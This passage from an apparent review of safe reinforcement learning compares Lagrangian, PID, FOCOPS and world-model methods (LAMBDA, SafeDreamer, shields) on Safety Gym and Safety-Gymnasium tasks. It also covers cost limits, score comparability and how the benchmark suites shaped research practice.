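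In *Saute RL*, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian performed almost identically on a task in which Car drives to a goal. Both had a return of 2.91, and their average costs were 16.75 and 16.65 respectively. The unconstrained algorithm had a return of 2.96 and a cost of 19.88, so neither method changed the robot's behaviour much. Because the constraint had so little effect, this test can't show which algorithm enforces it better.

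### PPO-Lagrangian with longer training

The most thorough later rerun is in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues at Leiden University. They used OmniSafe's code to train PPO-Lagrangian on four Point tasks and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with ten runs per setting and 35 million steps per run. They averaged scores over the last 5% of training.

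On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 22.83 ± 1.85 and a cost of 25.52 ± 0.56. The return is nearly twice that in SafePO's table, and the cost is two thirds as high. The return is also 87% of what SafePO's unconstrained PPO earned on the same task. PPO-Lagrangian's low returns on PointGoal1 in earlier experiments were therefore not an unavoidable result of the safety constraint.

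Longer training is one likely reason, but Spoor and colleagues also changed the network size, to two hidden layers of 512 units, and started the multiplier at 1 instead of 0.001. According to Ji and colleagues, a low starting value delays the agent's search for safe policies. Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the reward and cost gradients so that neither would dominate because of its units. Their experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

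They tested each of the eight tasks with two cost limits. In all 16 cases, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was below the limit or at most 11% above it. This strongly supports the 2019 finding that Lagrangian methods end up close to the limit, with more runs per task. However, they didn't train CPO, so their results can't show whether it is better or worse than PPO-Lagrangian.

The rerun also casts doubt on some of SafePO's Circle results. On PointCircle1 in SafePO's table, PPO earned 54.57 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 47.00, but CPO earned 92.10 and CPPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lagrangian with a different rule for the multiplier, earned 93.84. Constrained algorithms shouldn't normally earn 70% more than an unconstrained one. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, CPPO-PID earned 46.10 on this task with the same limit, about half of SafePO's figure. CarCircle1 has the same two clusters of returns.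 SafePO's runs may have used two versions of the task, in which case returns in different clusters aren't comparable.

### How sensitive the multiplier is

Spoor and colleagues mainly studied how much the result depends on the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10, ten runs each. This took 2,000 runs, and comparing ways to set the multiplier took another 480. The results let them plot return against cost and find the fixed value whose cost came closest to a given limit.

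To make the values comparable between tasks, they used the combined gradient

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\nabla J_r-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\beta\,\nabla J_c,\qquad \beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert}$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected cost. The factor $\beta$ gives the two gradients the same length, so at $\lambda=1$ they have equal influence on the update.

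The table shows the best fixed multiplier for each Point task, and the return and cost of PPO-Lagrangian, which has to learn its multiplier.

| Task | Best fixed $\lambda$, limit 25 | Best fixed $\lambda$, limit 10 | Return / cost, limit 25 | Return / cost, limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 41.80 / 19.94 | 42.43 / 9.61 |
| PointGoal1 | 2.31 | 4.67 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 6.62 / 9.06 |
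| PointButton1 | 4.33 | 7.95 | 5.59 / 26.73 | 0.47 / 7.78 |
| PointPush1 | 0.73 | 2.24 | 4.38 / 25.35 | 0.59 / 8.88 |

Even after the rescaling, the best multiplier for a limit of 25 is six times as large on PointButton1 as on PointPush1. This supports Ray and colleagues' argument that a designer can't choose a suitable penalty before training. Although the four tasks use the same robot, a multiplier that works for one may be far off for another.

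Knowing the best fixed multiplier doesn't guarantee a good result either. On the Ant velocity task with a limit of 25, agents trained with the best fixed value, 1.28, had an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least some of the runs must have failed badly. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 3,387 ± 23. The first version of the paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), had already concluded that a learned multiplier can match the best fixed one and sometimes beats it, because training proceeds differently when the multiplier changes.

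The right-hand columns show how much a benchmark score depends on the cost limit. Reducing the limit from 25 to 10 made no real difference to the return on PointCircle1, but it cut the return by 71% on PointGoal1 and by 92% on PointButton1. PPO-Lagrangian could therefore be reported as a strong baseline on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25 and as a failure with a limit of 10.

Spoor and colleagues call a cost limit more restrictive where lowering it slightly reduces return a lot. But their curves show what PPO can learn, and a better algorithm might lose less. Detours on PointGoal1 are short, so a perfect policy probably wouldn't lose 71% of its return at a limit of 10. They also ran a small test on PointCircle1 with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that reuses old data, and got a different, less favourable curve.

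They found no single best way to set the multiplier across all the tests. On PointCircle1, a fixed multiplier had the highest return within a cost limit of 10, and CPPO-PID had the highest within a limit of 25. They tried only one setting for CPPO-PID, and its cost on PointGoal1 was 27.47 with a limit of 10, so a better setting might change the ranking.

They advise testing Lagrangian algorithms at several limits, some where the return falls steeply and some where it hardly changes. They recommend limits of 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 5 and 400 for most of the velocity tasks. Their recommendations for the eight tasks don't include the customary limit of 25.

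## Newer algorithms tested on the suites

Since 2019, researchers have worked on the lagging Lagrange multiplier, simplified CPO's update, and built agents that learn to predict the results of their own actions. The predictive agents have some of the best published results on the navigation tasks, though often with sensors, cost limits or training lengths that differ from the baselines'.

### PID control of the multiplier

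To reduce the ordinary multiplier's lag, Stooke and colleagues kept its running total of excess cost and added two terms in 2020, following the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) design that is common in control engineering. After each batch, their rule sets

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

- $\Delta=J_c-d$ is the current excess over the limit.
- $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$, which never falls below zero.
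- $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if cost fell.

The experimenter chooses the three strengths $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. The integral term, $K_I I$, is the old multiplier. It is still needed because the other two terms vanish once cost settles at the limit, and an agent with a multiplier of zero would ignore cost again. The proportional term responds immediately when cost exceeds the limit and turns negative as soon as cost drops below it. The derivative term acts only while cost is rising, so it can raise the multiplier before cost reaches the limit.

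The table shows the earlier example of an endless cycle rerun with the new rule. The limit is 25, and a multiplier of 0.50 holds cost steady. The new rule keeps the step size of 0.01 and adds a proportional term with $K_P=0.005$.

| Batch | Cost, integral term only | Cost, both terms | Multiplier, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 25 | 17.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 10 | 13.8 | 0.41 |
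| 4 | 10 | 23.1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 25 | 29.7 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 40 | 28.3 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 40 | 24.3 | 0.51 |

With the old rule, the multiplier stays at its peak of 0.65 in batch 2. With both terms, it starts to fall in batch 2, and the swings shrink by about 30% per batch. A derivative term would help in batch 4, where cost is still below the limit but rising fast. With $K_D=0.005$ from that batch on, the multiplier would be 0.48 instead of 0.43, and the cost in batch 5 would be 25.0 instead of 29.7.

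In the weight-on-a-spring equation for training, the proportional term changes the friction from $M$ to $M+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$, where $\beta$ is the term's strength and $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the constraint. The added friction is never negative and acts along the direction in which cost oscillates.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1, with four runs per setting. Their baseline was the same program without the new terms, so the comparison isolates the control rule. They added up the excess cost over training without letting batches below the limit offset those above it. For $K_I$ below 0.1, proportional control reduced this total in all four environments. On DoggoGoal2, it also achieved combinations of high return and low excess cost that the baseline did not match at any $K_I$ they tried.

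They describe the results as a new state of the art for Safety Gym, but this is harder to judge because their setup differed from the 2019 experiment. Their policy used an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, while the 2019 policies had no memory. Their limit was 50 on DoggoGoal2 and between 50 and 200 on DoggoButton1, compared with 25 in the 2019 experiment. The tests show that PID control improves a given learner, but they don't show how far that learner is ahead of the 2019 scores.

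Later tests found smaller benefits from PID control. In *Saute RL*, it performed about as well as TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. When Car drove to a goal, a task with little excess cost to control, average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian. However, one episode in a hundred had a cost of at least 83 with PID control, compared with at least 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. PID control is a simple way to reduce oscillation, but it doesn't make a hard task easier to learn. SafePO's version, CPPO-PID, was among the eight algorithms that earned almost no reward on DoggoGoal2.

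The Saute algorithm from *Saute RL* made a much larger difference on the same task. It adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations and changes the reward when the budget runs out, so the policy can become more careful as cost builds up during an episode. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had no cost. Its return was 2.81, compared with 2.96 without a constraint.

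### A simpler update than CPO's

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid the approximate formulas and the large matrix that CPO needs for each update. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, first sets the network aside and finds the best action probabilities for CPO's problem if the policy could take any form. The answer has a formula:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

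Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the policy changes. Suppose a robot is equally likely to cut across the corner of a hazard or go around it. Cutting across has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1.2, while going around has advantages of −0.5 and −1.2. With $\tau = 1.5$, the formula raises the probability of cutting across to 59% if $\lambda = 0.2$ and lowers it to 38% if $\lambda = 0.725$.

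A network usually can't match these probabilities exactly in every state, so FOCOPS uses ordinary gradient steps to bring it as close as possible. FOCOPS also skips any state in which the policy has already moved too far, a safeguard that CPO lacks.

The formula requires the right values of $\lambda$ and $\tau$, which take too much computation to find for a large problem. In practice, Zhang and colleagues fix the temperature $\tau$ and update the multiplier $\lambda$ after each batch in proportion to the excess cost, as PPO-Lagrangian does. FOCOPS starts from CPO's problem but relies on a stored multiplier, which can lag. *CSPO* (2026) likewise classes it as a primal-dual method. CPO's bound on violations holds for the ideal policy $\pi^*$ only if the current policy is within the limit, and it does not carry over to the network trained to approximate $\pi^*$.

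Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six tasks with speed limits and two Circle tasks, running each task ten times. They did not test it in Safety Gym. The table shows three of the results, with return listed before cost.

| Task and cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 20.1 | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 152.0 | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
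| Ant in Circle, 50.0 | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 | 391 / 50.0 | 966 / 49.9 |

FOCOPS earned the highest return on every task except HalfCheetah, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more by going 9% over the limit. FOCOPS was also easy to tune. Changing its temperature setting reduced performance by 7.4% on average, and removing the cap on its Lagrange multiplier reduced it by 0.3%.

These are good results for a simpler algorithm, but fixed speed limits and walls are easier to learn than Safety Gym's hazards. In SafePO's tests, FOCOPS was among the algorithms that failed on DoggoGoal2.

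### Learning a model of the world

PPO, TRPO and CPO learn only from their latest batch of experience, so Ray and colleagues expected algorithms that reuse old experience or learn a world model to do better. A world model is a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and how much reward and cost it will receive, if it takes a given action. An agent with an accurate world model can practise on the model's predictions and make many of its mistakes there instead of in the environment.

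*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) presents LAMBDA, an agent that learns a world model, and tests it on Safety Gym. The agent's only observations are 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera on the robot. It stores all its experience, trains the world model on samples of that experience, and then trains the policy on 15-step sequences predicted by the model. Separate critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow each sequence.

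An agent that trains on a model's predictions may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. LAMBDA guards against this by drawing five slightly different versions of the model, based on how the network's weights have varied during training. Each version predicts the policy's return and cost, and the algorithm uses the highest of each. If the five cost predictions are 10, 15, 20, 24 and 30, their average of 19.8 is within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses 30 and makes the policy more careful. Using the highest return prediction encourages the agent to try behaviour that might turn out well.

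LAMBDA handles the cost constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared excess cost to the usual multiplier term. The penalty grows and shrinks with the current excess, so it dampens oscillation much as a proportional control term does.

Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the six SG6 tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 25. The last column shows LAMBDA's return divided by that of unconstrained PPO.

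| Task | Steps | Return | Cost | Cost rate in training | Relative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 | 1.08 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 | 0.90 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 | 1.28 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 | 0.29 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 | 5.40 |

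LAMBDA kept its average cost within the limit on all six tasks, which none of the three standard algorithms did. Its average relative return was 1.53, but this is misleading because it depends on DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA's relative return of 5.40 means that PPO earned only about 1.1. PPO had probably barely learned to walk, because according to As and colleagues, they recorded every method after one or two million steps, whereas Doggo trained for 100 million in 2019. Without DoggoGoal1, LAMBDA's average is 0.75 and CPO's is 0.98, although CPO exceeded the cost limit on every task.

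The evidence that LAMBDA learns from less experience is much stronger. It learned to walk Doggo to a few goals per episode in a fiftieth of the usual number of steps, without sensing Doggo's joint angles. It also had less information than the competing algorithms, whose lidar detects objects behind other objects. But it needed far more computation. One million steps took about 18 hours on a graphics card, and the policy trained on 12 million predicted steps for every real episode.

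During training, LAMBDA's cost rate exceeded the limit of 0.025 on five tasks. But the PointGoal1 runs were short, so each contained only about 34,000 unsafe steps, compared with 250,000 in a ten-million-step run at the limit. For a real robot, the total number of unsafe steps would matter more than the rate, and by that measure LAMBDA was much safer.

LAMBDA failed on PointPush1. Yarden As and colleagues suspected that the box hid the goal from the camera while the robot pushed it. They made the box partly transparent, and LAMBDA then learned to push it to the goal safely.

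They also replaced the trained policy with a planner that used the same world model but no critics. The planner did considerably worse, probably because it couldn't estimate the value of anything beyond its short predictions. LAMBDA had learned to turn until the goal came into view, but the planner often failed to find it.

### SafeDreamer and costs near zero

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed *SafeDreamer* to take almost no unsafe steps. Several of them also built Safety-Gymnasium. Their agent extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on that model's predictions.

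One version of SafeDreamer plans at each step by sampling 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicting the return and cost of each. If enough sequences keep the cost within the limit, it picks the safe ones with the highest return. Otherwise, it picks those with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it picked, repeats this for six rounds, and carries out only the first action before planning again. Another version avoids the delay of planning at every step by training a policy with an augmented Lagrangian on predicted sequences, as LAMBDA does.

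The planner scales up a short plan's predicted cost to compare it with the limit for the whole episode. In a 1,000-step episode, a 15-step plan with one unsafe step would have a scaled cost of about 67. With the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues chose, a plan passes only if its predicted cost before scaling is below 0.03. They did not use a limit of zero with camera input because the model predicts a tiny positive cost even in a completely safe place, so no plan would pass.

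The researchers trained SafeDreamer on five camera tasks (PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1), with five runs of two million steps on each. The version with a trained policy earned about as much return as earlier agents with world models, including LAMBDA, with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the return of unconstrained DreamerV3 with almost no cost. The paper shows these results as graphs but gives figures for FormulaOne, the racetrack task in Safety-Gymnasium, where SafeDreamer had a return of 25.3 and a cost of 0.43, compared with 32.2 and 56.4 for DreamerV3.

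Planning worked better than the trained policy on PointButton1, where the agent has to predict the paths of moving gremlins. The trained policy worked better on PointPush1, where the quickest method is to wedge the robot's front into a gap in the box. The planner's short action sequences seldom included that manoeuvre.

The comparison with other algorithms is fair in some respects, since Huang and colleagues gave the other methods the same limit of 2 and enlarged the networks of PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. But they also added a rear camera and repeated each action four times, so the scores can't be compared directly with LAMBDA's original scores. In two further tasks without cameras, they changed the observations and calculated cost from the predicted observations. That requires knowing the rule that defines an unsafe step, which PPO-Lagrangian has to learn by trial and error.

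SafeDreamer incurs almost no cost by the end of training, but it can incur more earlier because its model needs examples of accidents to learn to predict them. The agent's safety also depends on how accurate those predictions are. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct camera images, SafeDreamer's cost on PointGoal1 no longer fell.

### Planners and shields since 2025

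Recent work tries to limit the damage when those predictions are wrong. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, note that methods based on Dreamer struggle with many continuous controls. Their agent, SPOWL, trains a cautious policy with a limit of 0.1 as a fallback. The planner keeps only plans predicted to be at least as good as the policy's plans in both return and cost. If the policy's plans have an average predicted return of 6 and cost of 0.4, the planner rejects a plan with a predicted return of 8 and cost of 0.5. The robot takes the planned action only if the critics also rate it no worse than the policy's action in both return and cost.

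SPOWL replaces SafeDreamer's fixed threshold with one that adapts as the policy improves. Latyshev and colleagues report that it had almost no violations on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks and outperformed versions that didn't adapt. Its weak point is that the planner and the final check depend on the same learned estimates of future cost. If those estimates are too low in some part of the floor, a dangerous action can pass both.

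*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes an error of this kind. It uses a filter that hands control to a learned safe policy when the predicted safety of the next steps drops below a threshold. The filter's predictions came from data collected by a DreamerV3 policy. Once the filter started to intervene, the robot reached states that were rare in the data, and the predictions there were sometimes wrong. The paper proposes adjusting the threshold while the robot is running. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) instead tries to correct cost estimates that are too low.

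*RECREG* (2026) reports the clearest recent figures for low costs on PointGoal1. Its method adds a shield that can switch the robot to a recovery policy. The experiment used five runs of each method.

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no constraint | 22.2 | 0.056 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 0.011 |
| AMBS, an earlier shield | 16.7 | 0.004 |
| RECREG | 17.3 | 0.005 |

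If the rate is the share of steps that are unsafe, the four rates correspond to 56, 11, 4 and 5 unsafe steps per 1,000. RECREG had 91% fewer violations than DreamerV3 and kept 78% of its return. The augmented Lagrangian kept 86% of the return but had about twice as many violations as RECREG. SafeDreamer seemed to reach almost no cost on PointGoal1 without losing any return, so its result was either unusually good or partly due to its extra camera and repeated actions.

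Algorithms without a world model have also become more efficient by reusing old data. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two of these, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, which builds on soft actor-critic, on Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25 and three million steps. On PointGoal, AS-SAC had a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3, while VT-MPO had a return of 17.7 and a cost of 30.3. The margins of error on the costs were 11 and 18, respectively, so the results don't show that either algorithm reliably meets the limit. On CarButton, AS-SAC had a return of −1.6 and a cost within the limit, while VT-MPO had a return of 0.8 and a cost more than twice the limit.

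### When scores can't be compared

Results that two papers report on "CarGoal1" may come from different tasks. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) makes the simulator's time step 2.5 times the original to speed up learning. If nothing else changes, a robot that moved 2 cm per step now moves 5 cm. It can reach more goals in 1,000 steps, and it crosses a hazard 0.4 m wide in eight steps instead of 20. A limit of 25 steps inside hazards per episode then allows three crossings instead of one.

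*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also adopts another group's changes to Safety Gym to speed up training, and argues that the comparisons remain valid because every algorithm runs on the same tasks. This is true within the paper, but its scores can't be compared with those from the original tasks.

Some papers change the task itself. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) turns CarGoal1 into a problem with one fixed layout and a finite number of states. Its "task cost" is the number of decisions the robot needs to reach the goal, so it measures speed rather than safety. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) keeps the usual cost limit of 25 but rebuilds the Goal tasks for Point and Car in MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs many simulations at once. Scores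 from a rebuilt task need to be checked against scores from the original before the two are combined.

The cost limit varies too. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 40, SafeDreamer uses 2, and SPOWL trains its policy with 0.1. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the agent is given no cost limit and must infer what is unsafe from an expert's behaviour. In one test its average cost was 34.2, which is 30% below that of an unconstrained agent but would exceed a limit of 25.

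### What is solved and what remains hard

A task can reasonably be considered solved if an agent can stay within the limit and keep most of the return that an unconstrained agent earns. The table gives some of the best results for a limit of 25. Shares of the unconstrained PPO agent's return can exceed 100% because that agent may have trained too briefly.

| Task | Share of PPO's return | Result from | Input and training |
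|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 87% | Spoor and colleagues | Lidar, 35 million steps |
| CarGoal1 | 128% | As and colleagues | Camera, 1 million steps |
| PointGoal2 | 90% | As and colleagues | Camera, 1 million steps |
| PointButton1 | 29% | As and colleagues | Camera, 2 million steps |
| CarGoal2 | About 10% | SafePO | Lidar |
| DoggoGoal2 | Under 1% | SafePO | Lidar |

PointGoal1 is solved at this limit, since several methods reach returns of 18 or more at an average cost near or below 25. Most constrained algorithms also solve the speed-limit tasks, meeting the limit and earning roughly as much return as it allows. CarGoal1 is probably solved too, although PPO's short training inflates LAMBDA's share of PPO's return there and on PointGoal2.

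The result on PointGoal2 is more surprising, because the 2019 Lagrangian methods lost most of their return at Level 2. SafeDreamer's low costs on the same task support this result. World models seem to help when there are many hazards and vases, at least with the simplest robot.

At limits near zero, there is good evidence of success on only a few tasks. PointGoal1 is close to solved if about five unsafe steps per 1,000 are acceptable, and SafeDreamer's results suggest that PointPush1 and the first level of FormulaOne are too. At a limit of exactly zero, Wagner and colleagues found no algorithm that was both useful and reliably safe on the Level 2 Goal tasks. They didn't test SafeDreamer or LAMBDA, which use world models, so agents of that kind might do better.

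The Button tasks, which have moving gremlins and changing goals, remain hard even at a limit of 25. With the Point robot, LAMBDA and PPO-Lagrangian both scored only between 5 and 6, although they used different sensors and very different amounts of training. With the Car robot, the 2026 algorithms scored close to zero.

Results for Doggo depend heavily on the test conditions. LAMBDA learned to reach goals safely on DoggoGoal1, and Stooke and colleagues obtained relatively high returns on DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50 and a policy with memory. All eight of SafePO's constrained algorithms failed on DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 25 and no memory. No experiment has varied the limit and the memory separately, so it isn't clear which made the difference. SafeDreamer's main tests did not include Doggo.

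## How the suites are used in research

Researchers now widely use constrained problems, as Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is hard to tell whether Safety Gym caused this, because the mathematics, CPO and several of the test tasks are older than the suite.

### How common constrained problems are

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers often model safe reinforcement learning as a CMDP. It also lists five different definitions of safety, so the field still had no agreed definition three years after Safety Gym's release.

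The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues allows a rough count. They sort 46 entries, mostly one paper each, under seven forms of constraint. Of these, 22 limit the expected total cost, as Safety Gym's experiments do. No other form has more than eight entries. Splitting the entries by year shows a shift:

| Year of publication | Entries | Entries that limit expected total cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
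| Up to 2019 | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 2020 to 2023 | 34 | 18 | 53% |

This weakly supports the claim that Safety Gym set the default. Wachi and colleagues picked representative works for each form instead of drawing a random sample, and with only 12 early entries, two or three different choices would change the first share substantially. They also left out safe reinforcement learning that doesn't use constraints, such as methods that prepare for the worst case, so the table shows which constraint is most common among constrained methods, not how much of the field uses constraints.

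*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the suites, calls the limit on expected total cost the most widely adopted approach and Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe learning with continuous controls. It supports the first claim with three examples rather than a count. The paper also says that its experiments use this form of constraint because it is popular, so a standard can persist partly because it is already widely used.

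### What later benchmarks took over

Sven Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) has four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant) and four tasks, and runs on the PyBullet physics simulator. Its documentation gives the source of each task:

| Task | What the robot does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Moves to a series of goals among obstacles | Safety Gym |
| Circle | Runs around a circle without leaving a safe zone | The 2017 CPO paper |
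| Gather | Collects apples and avoids bombs | A 2016 benchmark, with costs from the CPO paper |
| Run | Runs between two boundaries, below a speed limit | A 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues |

Of the four tasks in Gronauer's benchmark, only Reach comes from Safety Gym, and the other three come from work that predates it.

Safety-Gymnasium had a larger share in a collection of recorded data called DSRL, which its developers describe in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In offline learning, the agent doesn't act while it learns. It receives recorded episodes, some safe and some unsafe, and has to work out a policy from them. DSRL has 38 datasets from three simulators:

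| Simulator | Datasets | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | Goal, Button, Push and Circle at two levels, with Point and Car, and five speed-limit tasks |
| MetaDrive | 9 | Driving on three kinds of road in three densities of traffic |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Run and Circle, with all four robots |

Researchers still test their methods on the collection, as in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

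However, offline learning doesn't test whether an agent explores safely, which Safety Gym was designed to measure. The agent learns from recordings of another agent that has already taken the unsafe steps, so it can't cause an accident during training and has no cost rate. These papers use the suite's tasks only to test whether the final policy is safe.

CRAX copies Safety-Gymnasium most closely. Tomilin and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote it for graphics processors because Safety-Gymnasium is slow. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which takes two weeks on one graphics processor, would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. Four of the eight tasks (Goal, Push, Circle and the speed-limit task) are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new.

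They also kept the cost limit of 25 for all eight tasks. On two of the new ones, in which a humanoid walks under a low ceiling and a two-legged walker steps between hazards, PPO ends within this limit at Level 1 without any constraint, so an algorithm can pass the safety test there without learning anything about safety. The Level 1 speed limits also match Safety-Gymnasium's to two decimal places.

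CRAX's speed also let Tomilin and colleagues test whether three training runs per algorithm on each task are enough, a practice that dates from Ray and colleagues' 2019 work. They ran every algorithm 20 times on each Level 1 task and calculated how uncertain the average score would be with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the average with three runs and ±22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly with more. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three happened to produce similar scores. Three runs are enough to detect a very large difference, such as CPO's overshoot in 2019, but not to rank algorithms with similar scores.

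### Did Safety Gym cause the change?

Researchers had good reasons to use CMDPs before 2019. Gu and colleagues mention substantial earlier work on problems with few states or simple linear structure, and describe only the use of neural networks on large continuous problems as new. A widely used 2015 survey already treated constraints as one of four main approaches to safe reinforcement learning, and Ray and colleagues said that their proposal built on prior work. A limit on expected total cost is also convenient for algorithms, with or without a benchmark.

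The suites probably made limits on expected total cost easier to choose by supplying code. Wachi and colleagues record which methods are available in five shared software libraries. Of the 22 entries that limit expected total cost, 13 are in at least one library, compared with only two of the 24 entries with other constraints. Three of the five libraries (Safety Starter Agents, SafePO and OmniSafe) come from the groups that built the two suites. Wachi and colleagues advise newcomers that existing libraries are the easiest way to start, which will usually mean starting with a limit on expected total cost.

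Later work reuses the suites' limit of 25, their speed thresholds and PPO-Lagrangian as the standard baseline, which is good evidence that the suites shaped how researchers run experiments. There is much weaker evidence that they also led researchers to state the problem as a CMDP, a formulation that would probably have become common anyway.

### Moving to a new task or a new safety rule

Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to use Safety Gym for two further problems. One is transfer, in which an agent that has learned one task must adapt to another task or to new safety rules. They conjectured that knowledge about safety would transfer well if the cost was separate from the reward.

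Tomilin and colleagues tested two training schedules for meeting a cost limit of 25 on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks. Each agent trained for 500 million steps. In the transfer condition, PPO learned the task without a cost limit for the first half of the steps, and a constrained algorithm then continued training the same network with the limit. In the second condition, the limit applied throughout, but the agent spent a third of its steps on each of the three levels, from easiest to hardest. They compared both schedules with training only on the hardest level, with the limit from the start.

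| Task | Easier levels first | No limit first |
|---|---|---|
| Point drives to goals | No improvement | No improvement |
| Robot arm reaches a target | Better, except with PID control | Over the limit, except with FOCOPS |
| Two-legged walker steps between hazards | Better | Better |
| Humanoid walks under a low ceiling | Better | No improvement |

Learning the task first and the safety rule later helped on only one of four tasks, the walker. It helped there because agents trained under the cost limit from the start became too cautious and stayed far below it, while an agent that already knew how to walk made better use of the allowed cost. On the robot arm task, learning the safety rule later made results worse, probably because the agent had learned movements that pass through hazards and didn't unlearn them.

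This experiment transfers skill at the task, but the 2019 conjecture is about transferring knowledge of danger, for which results are more encouraging. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gives CPO a learned summary of how dangerous each state is. An agent that reused this summary on a new task but learned its policy from scratch needed less experience and met the constraint sooner than an agent that learned both from scratch. An agent that reused both the policy and the summary also learned faster than one that reused only the policy.

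*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses the separation between reward and cost even more directly. It first trains an agent, called the guide, in a controlled setting where violations do no harm. The guide receives only costs, so it learns what is dangerous without learning a task. It then helps a second agent learn the real task. If a single reward combined the task with a safety penalty, the guide could not be trained before the task was known.

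*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) presents a method for reusing learned policies when the goal changes. For each policy, the agent stores the expected amount of each outcome that matters to reward or safety. Suppose a policy is expected to collect ten red objects and two blue ones, with 12 unsafe steps. If a new task gives a reward of 1 for each red object and 5 for each blue one, the agent can calculate, without running the policy, that its expected reward is 20, still with 12 unsafe steps. It can do the same for every stored policy and choose among those that satisfy the safety limit. The method compared well with a transfer method that ignores safety. The calculation works only if the new reward is a weighted sum of outcomes the agent has already learned to predict.

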